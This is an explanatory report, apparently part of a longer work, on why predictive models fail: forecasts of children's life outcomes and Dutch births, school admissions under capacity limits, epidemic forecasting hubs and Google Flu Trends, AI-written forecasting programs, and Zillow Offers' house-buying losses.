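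The table shows some of the outcomes with the highest R².

| Outcome at age 15 | Best method, R² | One input, R² |
|---|---|---|
| Caregiver married to the child's other parent | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Child's height | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Child's body mass index | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Household income | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Caregiver ever smoked regularly | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Doctor has diagnosed the child with asthma | 0.46 | 0.45 |

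Most of these things change slowly or, like a diagnosis, stay on record once they have happened. A family's situation when the child is nine is a good guide to its situation when the child is 15, and a model hardly improves on that. For height, the best method scored 0.62, almost twice as high as the single input, which was the child's sex. But when Cantrell and colleagues added the child's height relative to other children at age nine, a regression on the two inputs also scored 0.62.

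Outcomes that concerned only a parent were more predictable (median 0.11) than those that concerned only the child (median 0.02), possibly because adults' lives are more settled. Composite scales had a median of 0.06, compared with 0.02 for other outcomes, perhaps because averaging several answers cancels some of the noise in each. These differences are small next to the variation within each group, so an agency can't judge from the type of outcome alone whether its own model will work.

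The scores also do not apply directly to the models that agencies use. These often look weeks or months ahead instead of six years, and may learn from far more people, though usually with less information about each. But Cantrell and colleagues trained and tested their models on children of the same age in the same years. An agency has to apply what it learned from past families to future ones, so distribution shift can make its forecasts worse.

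### Where the error comes from

Two very different faults could produce a low R². In Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, the expected squared error of a model f has two parts:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y|X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y|X])²]

The first part is irreducible error, the spread of outcomes among people who look identical in the data. The second is learning error, the gap between the model's forecast and the true average for those people. At the clinic, the irreducible error was 0.120. If the records had given rates of 12% and 37% instead of the true 10% and 40%, learning error would have added only 0.0005.

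Learning error is so small there because the model has to estimate only two numbers. With 14 yes-or-no inputs there would be 16,384 kinds of patient, and most would not appear in 1,000 appointments. With 12,942 such inputs, the number of possible kinds of family has 3,896 digits. Researchers can simplify, for example by keeping 1,000 inputs and allowing them to interact only in pairs, but that still leaves 500,500 numbers to estimate from about 2,000 children.

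To find the sources of irreducible error, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 families from the contest, including many whose children had much better or much worse grades than the winning model predicted. The interviewer who led each conversation did not know the child's predicted or actual grades.

Some of the causes came after the survey at age nine, the last that the models could use. One girl, whom the researchers call Bella, had a happy childhood but struggled at school after her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed. Charles had a predicted grade average of 3.15 and reported 1.75. He attended an online school and had spent that term working in the basement, where he played video games. His grades recovered after his mother moved him back upstairs.

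Other causes existed by then but were missing from the data. Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities, but an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school each morning and her grandparents provided an address near a better school. The survey did not record this help. The model predicted a grade average of 3.04 for Lola, and she achieved 3.75. Hennessey had answered in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four options. In the interview she described physical fights and being thrown out of the house. Her average was 1.25, while the model had predicted 2.71. The model did not have these details, so it could not use them to distinguish her from other children who had chosen the same answer.

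These are explanations in hindsight, and other children probably lost a parent or had a helpful neighbour without any visible effect on their grades. The interviews also did not uncover a short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the forecasts. They do show why "more data" is an ambiguous remedy. Data on more families would reduce learning error but not irreducible error. Asking each family more questions would reduce irreducible error, despite its name, but could increase learning error, because the model would have more to learn from the same number of families.

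### Births in the Netherlands

The Dutch authorities keep linked records on the whole population, which allowed researchers to test both remedies. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes PreFer, a 2024 contest. Its 147 participants used data up to 2020 to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023.

The registers cover taxes, jobs, education, benefits, housing and family ties, mostly since the mid-1990s, and provided training data on about four million people. The survey had known outcomes for only 987 people, but Sivak, Pankowska and colleagues (2024), in *Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data*, count more than 30,000 variables in it. These include values and personality, as well as whether people intend to have children, which no register records.

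The contest scored yes-or-no predictions of whether a person would have a child. Recall is the share of correct predictions among people who had a child, and precision is the share of correct predictions among people the model predicted would have one. A model that predicts a child for everyone has perfect recall but poor precision, while a model that predicts a child only for the likeliest person may have perfect precision but poor recall. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and it is high only if both are high.

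The best register model had a recall of 64% and a precision of 55%. Out of 1,000 people in the registers, 150 had a child. The model identifies 96 of them, misses 54 and wrongly predicts a child for about 79 others. It is right about 87% of the time, but a program that predicts no children for anyone would be right 85% of the time. The table compares this model with the best survey model.

| Per 1,000 people | Registers | Survey |
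|---|---|---|
| Had a child | 150 | 220 |
| Correctly named | 96 | 145 |
| Missed | 54 | 75 |
| Wrongly named | 79 | 14 |
| F1 | 0.59 | 0.76 |

The two F1 scores are not directly comparable because having a child was more common in the survey sample, which alone raises F1. If 220 in 1,000 people in the registers had had a child, the register model would have scored about 0.65 with the same error rates. The survey score is also uncertain, with a 95% range of 0.68 to 0.83, because it comes from only 395 people. When Sivak and colleagues adjusted the survey data to match the registers' base rate, the survey model's F1 fell to 0.63. They also tested both models on the same people, and the survey model had the smaller squared error. So the register model predicted no better than the survey model, even though it was trained on about 4,000 times as many people.

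The most important input was whether people intended to have a child, and when. A regression that used only this information had an F1 of 0.64, and only 38% of the contest's survey models scored higher. Two of the models scored substantially lower when the researchers retrained them without it, and none of the thousands of other variables made up for the loss. People's plans evidently contain a lot of information that is not in their tax records or their other answers.

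More elaborate methods did not help either. The best register model was an ensemble of decision trees, an established technique. One team trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind large language models, on lives written as sequences of events. Another fine-tuned a language model on life histories written as ordinary text. Both models had an F1 of 0.57.

The five best register models all missed the same 21% of people who had a child, or about 32 of the 150 in the example. As with the American families, this is partly a result of the method. Suppose 100 people each have a 35% chance of having a child, and 35 of them do. A model that gives each of them 35% is perfectly calibrated, but if only probabilities above 50% count as a yes, it misses all 35. F1 therefore cannot show whether the underlying probabilities were accurate. The choice of threshold also affects comparisons with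 simple models. A regression on age, sex, education, partnership and existing children had an F1 of 0.19 on the registers, but it used a fixed threshold of 50%, while several teams had tuned theirs to raise F1. Some of the threefold improvement may come from this tuning.

### How predictable could births be?

Births are unusual among life events because medicine offers estimates of how much they depend on chance. Sivak and colleagues used these estimates to simulate a population in which births depend only on age, partnership, intentions and chance. Everyone who has a partner and wants a child within three years starts trying at once. Chance then determines how fertile each person is, in which month conception happens and whether the pregnancy lasts. People who do not want a child have one only if contraception fails. The researchers fitted a model to the simulated births and gave it all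 three personal characteristics, so any error was due to chance.

If contraceptive failure accounts for 1% of births, that model has an F1 of 0.94 for a population like the survey's and 0.96 for one like the registers'. If it accounts for 17%, the estimated share of Dutch births that are unplanned, the figures are 0.86 and 0.88. The true share is hard to determine. Among women in the survey who had a partner and expected no more children, 12 of 337 had a child within three years, though some may have changed their minds.

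The best models are well below this ceiling. To reach it, the survey model would have to identify between 83% and 99% of the people who had a child, up from 66%, without wrongly predicting a child for any more people. That share (recall) rose by only eight percentage points among the high-precision models over the whole contest. The ceiling is also uncertain. Health or genetic data could predict some of what the simulation leaves to chance, which would raise it, but real couples hesitate, separate and change their plans, which would lower it. On balance, Sivak and colleagues expect the real ceiling to be lower than their estimate.

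The size of the registers helps to separate the two kinds of error. When the researchers trained the best register model on a sample as small as the survey's, its F1 was 0.50. The score rose with more people up to about 100,000 and barely rose after that. This plateau and the similar scores of very different methods suggest that learning error was no longer the main problem, although an untried method might have found more in the same records. Missing information clearly was a problem, because adding the register model's forecast to the survey model raised its F1 from 0.63 to 0.68 among people with both kinds of data.

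### When the outcome depends on other applicants

Unlike conceiving a child, getting a place at a selective school depends on who else applies. *Capacity Constraints Make Admissions Processes Less Predictable* (Dong, Garg and Dean, 2026) shows that this dependence can make a model's predictions fail even when neither the student nor the school's rules have changed.

A hypothetical school with two seats gives the first to the applicant with the best English score and the second to the remaining applicant with the best maths score. Ana has 90 in English and 60 in maths, Ben has 60 and 85, and both get in. A third applicant with 95 in English and 50 in maths would displace Ana, while one with 50 in English and 95 in maths would displace Ben. A model that gives each student a single score and admits the top two must rank either Ana or Ben higher, so it is wrong in at least one of these cases.

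Dong and colleagues proved that this holds in general. No model that ranks students by one score can reproduce a rule under which different newcomers displace different people. A model that judges each student alone against a fixed cut-off cannot reproduce any rule with a limited number of seats. Under some rules, a single newcomer can change several other decisions. If a music programme wants equal numbers of violinists and cellists, one more cellist applying can lead it to admit a violinist it had rejected and turn away two bassists.

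They then tested the effect on 199 high school programmes in New York City by simulating admissions for the real applicants of 2021 and 2022 under the same published rules, so that only the applicants differed. For each programme they trained a model on 2021 and tested it on groups with more and more applicants from 2022. Accuracy barely fell for programmes that used a single ranking, but it fell further for those that filled seats from several rankings, such as one for each band of middle-school grades. It fell even for the 2021 applicants, whose records the model had trained on, because the newcomers had changed who got in.

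This is concept shift, like the change at the clinic after it began to charge, and checking each student's inputs would not detect it. New York's tool for applicants avoids the problem by simulating the admission rules on a whole pool of applicants. An employer that hires by interview has no such rules to simulate. The job applicant's chances depend on rivals, whom a model of individual applicants leaves out.

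### Are lives unpredictable, or only these data?

Cass Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, takes the wider view that AI will never predict some kinds of outcome. In Sunstein (2024), in *The AI Calculation Debate*, the reason is "not in randomness, but in an absence of adequate data", above all about how people influence one another. The title refers to the twentieth-century dispute over whether central planners could ever know enough to run an economy. According to The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously*, Sunstein cites the Fragile Families contest as evidence that much of any individual life is functionally unpredictable. (That summary describes the models as slightly better than chance at forecasting the following year. The winners' narrow lead was over the four-variable regression, and the forecasts looked six years ahead.)

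In a talk reported in Harvard Law School's *What AI's good at and what it's not*, Sunstein argued that algorithms often outperform people where good data exist. As one example of where they do not, he gave the singer-songwriter Connie Converse, who was almost unknown when she disappeared in 1974. In 2023 a New York radio station happened to play one of her songs, and a student who heard it tracked down her brother. A reissue, a book and wide recognition followed.

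Freiesleben and Zezulka object that the contest cannot support such a general conclusion. Low scores show a limit on predictability only if the models were varied enough, the dataset was large enough and the relevant facts were recorded. The 160 teams covered the methods available at the time, but they had more than three times as many inputs as families, and the interviews found important facts that the survey had missed. The children were also poorer than average and at a volatile age. Studies of other groups have made more accurate predictions, including an R² of 0.53 for the hourly wages of people in their forties. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore accept a narrower claim, that predictions from the data typically available are likely to be inaccurate, particularly for young and marginalised people.

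The Dutch results strengthen the narrower claim, because accuracy stayed low even with data on millions of people. They also weaken any claim that the limit has been reached, since one question about intentions improved predictions more than decades of official records did. The two sides agree that data are missing and disagree mainly about whether anyone could collect them, which depends on the outcome being predicted. An agency can learn about people's plans by asking them, but it can't collect data in advance on unforeseen events, such as the death of a nine-year-old's father three years later.

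Newer methods may narrow the gap. Cantrell and colleagues did not try TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on many kinds of tables, or models that represent a life as a sequence of events or as text, so how well these would predict the 484 outcomes is unknown. The Dutch contest included a life-sequence model and a language model, but it ended in October 2024, and language models have improved greatly since then. A stronger model could reduce learning error and might infer more from the same records, but it would still have no information about events after the last entry. Sivak and colleagues propose repeating the task with later groups of Dutch residents, which would show how much the new methods add.

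## Epidemic forecasts: errors at the turning points

Epidemics fall somewhere between weather and individual lives in how predictable they are. Equations describe how an infection spreads through a population, but the result depends on how often people meet, and people change that when they are worried or when their government tells them to. Forecasters also rely on reports of illness, which arrive late and miss anyone who never sees a doctor. Google once tried to avoid the delay by using search data.

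### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, estimated the current level of influenza in the United States from what people typed into Google's search engine. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, publishes the share of doctor visits that are for influenza-like illness, but Google's estimate came out one to two weeks earlier. According to *Social media*, a review of outbreak surveillance, Google tracked 50 million common queries in each state, tested how well each one matched the CDC's figures and combined the best 45 in a linear formula:

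log odds of a flu-related visit = a + b × log odds of a flu-related search

The odds of something with probability p are p/(1 − p). Google fitted a and b to past data. The formula works as long as the same amount of illness produces the same amount of searching. Suppose b is 1 and the current estimate is 2% of visits. If a news story doubles the odds of a flu-related search, the estimate rises to 3.9% even if nobody else falls ill.

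*Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* recounts how Flu Trends went wrong at critical times twice in five years. In 2009 it missed the first American wave of the H1N1 pandemic. In the 2012–13 season it greatly overestimated flu and placed the peak three weeks late. The usual explanation for the overestimates is that news coverage of flu was heavy and the formula could not separate searches about flu from searches about similar illnesses. This is concept shift, a change in the relation between searches and illness. Google refitted the model after each failure. In *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011) describe the version of September 2009, which tracked the pandemic's second wave better, but only because it used data from the first.

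Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015. *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* argues that its bad reputation is probably undeserved, because the best-known study of its errors came after an anomalous season when the errors were much larger than before. This fairly defends its average accuracy, but health agencies most need good estimates in anomalous seasons. Researchers still use search data, now usually alongside official reports. Garrido-Garcia, Clemente and colleagues (2026), in *A real-time early warning system to anticipate respiratory disease outbreaks*, combine the two to predict when outbreaks will start.

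### Nearly ten million COVID-19 forecasts

Much of the evidence on epidemic forecasting comes from forecast hubs. A hub collects forecasts of the same quantity from many teams every week, in a standard format, and scores them once the outcome is known. The CDC has run a hub for influenza, called FluSight, since the 2013–14 season. In April 2020 it set up another for COVID-19 with a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst.

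Hubs score forecasts with the weighted interval score, which is lower for better forecasts. For a 95% range, the score adds 2.5% of the range's width and, if the outcome falls outside, the distance by which the range missed it. A range of 1,000 to 2,000 cases adds 25 for its width, and if 2,500 cases occur, the miss adds another 500. The full score averages such terms over several ranges and the central forecast, so forecasters gain nothing by making their ranges needlessly wide. A relative score compares the result with that of a baseline model, which forecasts last week's number for each of the next four weeks. A relative score below 1 means the forecast did better than the baseline.

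*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases that 24 teams submitted between July 2020 and December 2021. Only seven of 22 models beat the baseline on state forecasts. The 95% ranges contained fewer than 50% of outcomes in the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. Teams generally forecast too few cases while numbers were rising and too many while they were falling. They were most likely to predict further increases at the peak.

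The baseline always forecasts no change, yet it scored better than most teams while cases were rising or falling. Its ranges were wider, so they expressed less certainty about a trend that was wrong. In December 2021, as Omicron arrived, case numbers fell outside the 95% range for most places at every lead time, and the CDC stopped publishing case forecasts. Forecasts of deaths were more reliable because reported cases give warning of deaths, while routine health data contain no similar warning of cases.

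Machine-learning models failed, and so did other kinds. Some teams used mechanistic models, which calculate how many people move between groups such as susceptible, infectious and recovered. Others used statistical models, which extend patterns in past counts, or machine-learning models, which do the same with more flexible formulas. The few models that beat the baseline on both state and national forecasts included a mechanistic model from Columbia University and a neural network from Microsoft.

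The most accurate entry, LNQ-ens1, combined three machine-learning models, with weights its developers set by hand each week. It was the only entry whose 95% prediction intervals contained at least 90% of outcomes at national, state and county level. But its forecasts stopped in June 2021, before the Delta and Omicron waves, so its record covers only one of the three waves in which interval coverage fell sharply.

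### Why turning points are hard

Growth compounds, so a small error in the growth rate becomes a large error in the forecast. Suppose a city has 1,000 new cases a week, and a model assumes the number will grow by 50% a week. It will forecast about 5,060 new cases a week after four weeks. If the true growth rate is 40%, there will be only about 3,840, and if it is 60%, about 6,550. The error is larger if the trend changes. If people start to stay at home after one week, and cases fall by 20% a week from then on, there will be 768 new cases in the fourth week, and the forecast will be more than six times too high.

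A modest change in behaviour can turn a growing epidemic into a shrinking one. An epidemic grows if each infected person infects more than one other on average, and shrinks if the average is below one. If the average is 1.1, an 18% cut in contacts brings it down to about 0.9.

Reporting delays can hide a turning point. If only 70% of the latest week's cases have reached the database, a rise from 1,000 to 1,500 looks like a rise from 1,000 to 1,050, and a fast-growing epidemic seems almost flat. Statisticians correct for the usual delay, but delays lengthen when laboratories are busy. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia’s pandemic response* (Moss, Tobin and colleagues, 2026) describes how reporting delays had grown substantially in Victoria in July 2020, and even the corrected counts for the latest days were too low.

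People and governments also react to the epidemic, often before the reaction shows in the data. Only three of the 26 models that Lopez and colleagues evaluated assumed that behaviour would change during the forecast period. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) reports that seven of 28 models of deaths did so. It adds that people may react to the forecasts too, which would make these performative predictions. For example, a forecast of full hospitals might persuade a governor to close restaurants, and the hospitals might then not fill up.

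The COVID-19 hub asked teams to allow for every possible change in policy and behaviour, but most models assumed a particular course of events. A poor score can therefore mean either that a team misjudged the disease or that it understood the disease but did not foresee a lockdown.

### The influenza season of 2022–23

The 2022–23 influenza season began early in the United States. Weekly hospital admissions passed 1,000 before October, climbed to 26,600 in early December and fell to 3,000 by the end of January. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (Mathis, Webber and colleagues, 2024) scored the forecasts. The table shows some of the models, including the FluSight ensemble, which takes the median of the teams' forecasts.

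| Model | Type | Relative score | 95% coverage, 1 week ahead | 95% coverage, 4 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOBS-GLEAM | Mechanistic | 0.61 | 81% | 78% |
| CMU-TimeSeries | Statistical | 0.67 | 86% | 87% |
| MIGHTE-Nsemble | Combination, partly machine learning | 0.73 | 86% | 77% |
| FluSight ensemble | Median of the teams' forecasts | 0.77 | 86% | 78% |
| VTSanghani-ExogModel | Machine learning | 0.98 | 66% | 58% |
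| Baseline | No change | 1.00 | 79% | 70% |
| JHU-CovidSP | Mechanistic | 1.88 | 87% | 74% |

Mechanistic models ranked both first and last, so a model's type was a poor guide to its accuracy. The season's averages also hide how poorly the forecasts did in the weeks that mattered most. The ensemble's 95% ranges for forecasts one week ahead contained only 29% of outcomes in their worst week, in late November. For forecasts four weeks ahead, the lowest weekly figure was 15%.

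Only one entry kept its coverage above 80% from October to January, while admissions rose and peaked. It came from a laboratory at Lehigh University and relied on human judgement. The full-season ranking excludes it because it supplied less than 75% of the requested forecasts. The result is promising for human forecasters, but it comes from one entry in one season, and high coverage alone does not show skill because anyone can achieve it by giving very wide ranges. Still, wider ranges would have reduced the other models' overconfidence.

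*A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten seasons between 2014–15 and 2024–25. Before the pandemic, when teams forecast doctor visits, statistical models generally did better than mechanistic and machine-learning models. They did not do so consistently in the later seasons, when teams forecast hospital admissions. No type of model was best throughout, but the CDC's ensemble was among the top forecasts every year. Teams that had taken part for longer tended to be more accurate, a link that was statistically significant in four seasons. Their experience may explain this, but weaker teams may also have dropped out.

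### Warnings from outside the case counts

In Australia, forecasters under contract to the government met every week to decide which models to trust. Two of the four teams used mechanistic models of the kind described above, one simulated chains of infection, and one used a statistical model fitted to case counts from around the world. Moss and colleagues evaluated their own forecasts, about 100,000 predictions from July 2020 to December 2022. The combined forecast was best or second best about two-thirds of the time. Its relative error was nearly three times as large four weeks ahead as one week ahead.

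The errors had the same pattern as in the United States. Forecasts made two to four weeks before a peak were usually too low, and those made from the week before a peak to the week after were usually too high. During the first Omicron wave, in January 2022, the forecasts consistently put the peaks about two weeks late. The mechanistic models had not allowed for how much less vaccines protected against Omicron, and people were mixing less during the school holidays. Officials needed to know when cases would peak because so many workers were ill that food supplies were running short. The message that the peak would come within weeks was still useful to them.

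The forecasters did predict one turning point. In their report of 11 June 2022, they forecast that cases would keep falling everywhere. Five days later they received genetic data from New South Wales, which let them estimate how much faster a new variant, BA.5, was spreading than the others. They added this estimate to the mechanistic models, and the next forecasts showed cases rising in every state and territory, although reported cases had not yet begun to increase. They began to rise later that month and peaked in July. The statistical model was more accurate than the mechanistic ones on most days, but the mechanistic models had a parameter for how fast a variant spreads, so the forecasters could account for BA.5's faster spread before it affected the case counts.

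Longer forecasts can be right about the total number of hospital admissions but wrong about individual diseases. In August 2025 the CDC's experts expected the coming winter's combined peak of hospital admissions for COVID-19, influenza and RSV (respiratory syncytial virus) to be within 20% of the previous winter's. CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* reports that they were right: the peak was 16.6 per 100,000 people, compared with 19.5 the winter before. But they had expected the COVID-19 peak to be similar or higher, and it fell from 4.2 to 2.0. RSV peaked in late February instead of December or January. The CDC suggests several reasons for the low COVID-19 peak, including immunity from a large summer wave and the absence of a new variant that could evade immunity. The forecast would have helped a hospital plan its total number of beds, but not its stock of COVID-19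 drugs or its staffing for the RSV peak.

### Why averaging helps less than it should

Combining forecasts works because errors in different directions cancel out. If N models are unbiased, with errors of the same typical size σ and a correlation of ρ between each pair, the typical error of their average is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

Averaging 28 models with independent errors reduces the error from σ to 0.19σ, or by 81%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, the average of 28 models has an error of 0.78σ, and adding more models cannot bring it below 0.77σ. Averaging just four models would give 0.84σ. With a correlation of 0.9, averaging all 28 reduces the error by only 5%.

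Dudley and Eisenberg (2026), in *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, found that different models' errors in forecasting cases for the COVID-19 hub had an average correlation of about 0.60. The models fell into a few families, and when the researchers sorted them into four groups, the correlation within groups was 0.91. Most teams used similar methods, and nearly all relied on the same counts of cases, admissions and deaths. The hub's combined forecast of deaths had 66% of the baseline's error, while the best single model had 67%. This comparison slightly understates the benefit of combining forecasts, because nobody knew in advance which model would be best.

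Correlated errors do the most harm at turning points. If no team's data contain any sign of next week's lockdown, every forecast errs in the same direction, and averaging doesn't remove the error. Averaging also lowers the forecast peak when models disagree about its timing. Suppose half the models forecast 1,000 admissions in week two and 400 in week four, and the other half forecast the reverse. Their average is 700 in both weeks, which no model forecast. Mathis and colleagues note that ensembles therefore tend to forecast too little activity during steep rises and too much during steep falls.

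Dudley and Eisenberg propose that hubs reward models for what they add to the ensemble as well as for their own accuracy. A mediocre model that uses different information, such as the genetic data in Australia, may improve the ensemble more than another good model of the usual kind.

### A language model that predicts behaviour

Where epidemic models leave out people's behaviour, one remedy is to model it. *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with a system called GABLE. It starts from diaries in which French people recorded everyone they met on an ordinary day before the pandemic. For each week, the system gives a language model a diary, the diarist's age, the current restrictions and the state of the epidemic, and the language model selects which of those meetings would still take place. The system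 adds up the remaining contacts by age group and passes them to a mechanistic model, which calculates infections and hospital admissions. The new admissions then go back to the language model for the following week.

The simulated behaviour was plausible. During the first lockdown, contacts fell from 12.7 a day to between 3.2 and 3.7, depending on the language model, compared with an estimate of 3.4 from mobility data.

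Mao and colleagues then made forecasts from 13 consecutive weeks in the autumn of 2020, each looking up to four weeks ahead. They compared GABLE with the same mechanistic model driven by mobility data and with three standard statistical methods. GABLE's 95% ranges contained 96.2% of outcomes, compared with 71.2–82.7% for the alternatives. Its average weighted interval score, where lower is better, was 1,298, compared with 2,443 for the mobility version. Its advantage over the best statistical method came entirely from forecasts two to four weeks ahead, which left more time for behaviour to change.

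GABLE made its largest errors in the forecasts from the weeks of 12 and 26 October, just before France's second lockdown. The forecasts assumed that existing restrictions would stay in place, so the system simulated 38–51% more contacts than it did when the researchers later gave it the actual restrictions. It could estimate how people would respond to a rule, but it could not predict that the government would make one. Part of the turning-point problem therefore remains unsolved, though officials choosing between policies can enter each option they are considering. With the actual policies entered, the typical error was 2.8% after one week and 21.7% after four.

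The coverage figures rest on little data. Thirteen four-week forecasts give 52 weekly outcomes, so 96.2% coverage means that 50 of them fell within the predicted range, and many of the forecasts cover the same weeks. The test was also retrospective, and the language model may have learned about the French epidemic in training. Mao and colleagues hid the dates and the name of the disease, and results were similar when they removed more clues or revealed the episode outright. They acknowledge that this does not rule out leakage. A live test in a new epidemic would show whether the results hold without it.

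### Forecasting programs written by AI

Google has instead used AI to write forecasting programs. In its Empirical Research Assistance system, a language model writes a program, the system scores it on past data, and the model revises the most promising versions. The cycle repeats many times, and the finished program makes the forecasts. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) reported that such programs had an average weighted interval score of 26 for COVID-19 admissions in the 2024–25 season, compared with 29 for the CDC's ensemble.

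Bracher and Funk (2026) showed in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* that this comparison was unfair. Hospitals revise their figures for weeks, and Google's programs used the final figures, while the teams in the CDC's ensemble had only the provisional ones. Where the latest figure barely changed afterwards, Google's programs and the ensemble performed equally well. Where it changed by more than a quarter, Google's error was 31% lower. Nine of the 1,430 combinations of state and week produced a fifth of Google's overall advantage. Bracher and Funk attribute virtually all of that advantage to the revised data, though they consider matching the CDC's ensemble impressive in itself.

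Google then entered a revised system in the hubs, which required forecasts to be submitted before the outcomes occurred. Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search*, report that in the 2025–26 season its combined forecasts consistently matched or beat the CDC's ensembles for influenza, COVID-19 and RSV. Bracher and Funk, who had criticised the earlier result, confirm that it topped the leaderboard for all three. Google Research (2026) discloses that the biostatistician who runs the influenza and COVID-19 leaderboards is a consultant on Google's project. This matters less here than it would in a retrospective test, where researchers can adjust a method after seeing the outcomes. The influenza comparison was also partly between Google and itself, because the CDC's ensemble included Google's model, according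 to the CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of December 10, 2025* (2025).

A forecasting model's ranking can change quickly, so one season is a short record to judge it by. Influpaint is a machine-learning model that fills in the rest of an influenza season much as an image generator fills in a missing part of a picture. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) reports that it ranked 24th of 27 models in FluSight in 2023–24 and first of 36 a year later by the same measure. By relative score, it ranked only 11th in the second year. Its developers had improved the method between the two seasons, so the rise may not have been entirely luck.

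A season-long score is also a poor measure of accuracy in the few weeks when the trend turned. In November 2026, CDC's *RSV Ensemble Forecasts* (2026) still warned that combined forecasts may not reliably predict rapid changes in disease trends.

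## Zillow Offers: house prices when sellers can pick the model's mistakes

Forecasters miss turning points in house prices, as they do in epidemics. A company that buys houses based on its forecasts has a further problem, because owners decide which of its offers to accept, and they know their houses better than the company does. Zillow, an American property website, bought and resold houses in this way from 2018 to 2021 under the name Zillow Offers. The division that ran it lost $881 million before tax in 2021, according to Zillow's *4Q21 Shareholder Letter* (2022).

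### From small pilots to 9,790 houses

Through Zillow Offers, homeowners could ask Zillow to buy their house. Zillow estimated the house's value, bought it if the owner accepted the offer, repaired it and put it back on the market. Companies in this business call themselves iBuyers, short for instant buyers. Zillow already published Zestimates, automated estimates of the current values of more than 100 million American homes. To buy houses, it also had to predict what each one would sell for three to six months later.

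The business started with small pilots, according to Fortune (2022), and was growing very fast when it closed. It bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032 in the third quarter of 2021, Michigan Public (2021) reported. At the end of September it owned 9,790 homes, about three times as many as at the end of June. Zillow's *Exhibit 99.2*, part of a regulatory filing, values them at $3.76 billion.

On 2 November Zillow (2021) announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its staff, some 2,000 people. It also wrote down the value of its unsold houses by $304 million, because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. That is about $31,000 per house, or 7.5% of what they had cost. Rich Barton, the chief executive, said that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated".

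The houses Zillow sold in the third quarter still made an average profit of $7,081 each after repairs, selling costs and interest. Zillow had owned them for 74 days on average, so it had typically bought them in spring or early summer. The later purchases did much worse. In the fourth quarter Zillow sold 8,353 houses at an average loss of $24,738 before interest.

Even so, Zillow's November forecast was too pessimistic. The company had expected another $240–265 million of losses on the value of its houses that quarter, but resale prices were higher than expected and the write-down was $93 million. That brought the write-downs for the two quarters to about $400 million. The Real Deal (2022) gives a figure of more than half a billion dollars, which matches the total implied by the November forecast.

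### A market unlike the past

In its earnings call on the day of the announcement, Zillow (2021) told investors that it had aimed to keep its average result within 2% of break-even. It had used historical data and simulations to check that its forecasts were accurate enough for that. Then the pandemic briefly froze the housing market, and afterwards prices rose at an unprecedented rate. This was distribution shift, and the forecasts missed in both directions. The average return on a house, as a share of its sale price, went from a gain of 5.8% in the second quarter of 2021 to a loss of 6.2% in the fourth. Zillow profited from its error in the spring because houses sold for more than it had predicted.

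Other forecasters' predictions differed by more than Zillow's 2% margin. Fortune (2021) reported in October that the data company CoreLogic expected American house prices to rise 2.2% over the next 12 months, while the mortgage company Freddie Mac expected 5.3% for 2022. Zillow's public forecast was higher than both. These forecasts covered a longer period than Zillow Offers needed to predict, but they suggest that forecasters knew little about where prices were heading.

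An error in the market forecast affects every house, so buying more houses does not average it out. Zillow had paid about $4 billion for the houses it held, so overestimating the whole market by 5% would mean a loss of about $200 million.

### Owners who know more than the model

Zillow could have lost money even with a perfect forecast of the market. Suppose ten houses are each worth $300,000. A model values five at $285,000 and the other five at $315,000, and the company offers those amounts. The model's average error is zero, so a test on all ten houses would find no bias. But the owners know what their houses are worth, or can ask a local agent. Only the five with high offers sell, so the company overpays by $15,000 on every house it buys.

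This is adverse selection, which happens when one side of a deal knows more and the other side tends to end up with the deals that are bad for it. In the weather studies, forecasts looked biased on record-breaking days because researchers had selected those days afterwards. Here the owners select which sales go through, and the company loses money because of the resulting bias.

Bidding lower does not solve the problem if owners care only about price. If the company takes $10,000 off every offer, the same five owners sell and it still overpays by $5,000. If it takes off more than $15,000, nobody sells. An iBuyer can make money only because some owners will accept less for a quick and certain sale.

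Suppose all ten owners would take $280,000. The company also has to pay to hold, finance and resell each house. In the third quarter of 2021 these costs came to 4.6% of Zillow's sale prices, which would be about $13,800 here. The table shows the results of three policies, excluding repair costs.

| Model's error | Taken off every offer | Houses bought | Average price paid | Result per house |
|---|---|---|---|---|
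| $15,000 either way | $5,000 | 10 | $295,000 | $8,800 loss |
| $15,000 either way | $35,000 | 5 | $280,000 | $6,200 profit |
| $3,000 either way | $17,000 | 10 | $283,000 | $3,200 profit |

With the less accurate model, the company makes money only if it bids low enough that half the owners refuse. Barton gave a high refusal rate as one of the reasons for closing, since only about 10% of the serious sellers who asked Zillow for an offer went on to sell to it. Some of them may have refused because Zillow bid low to allow for its model's errors. A company needs a very accurate model to buy profitably from most of the people who ask.

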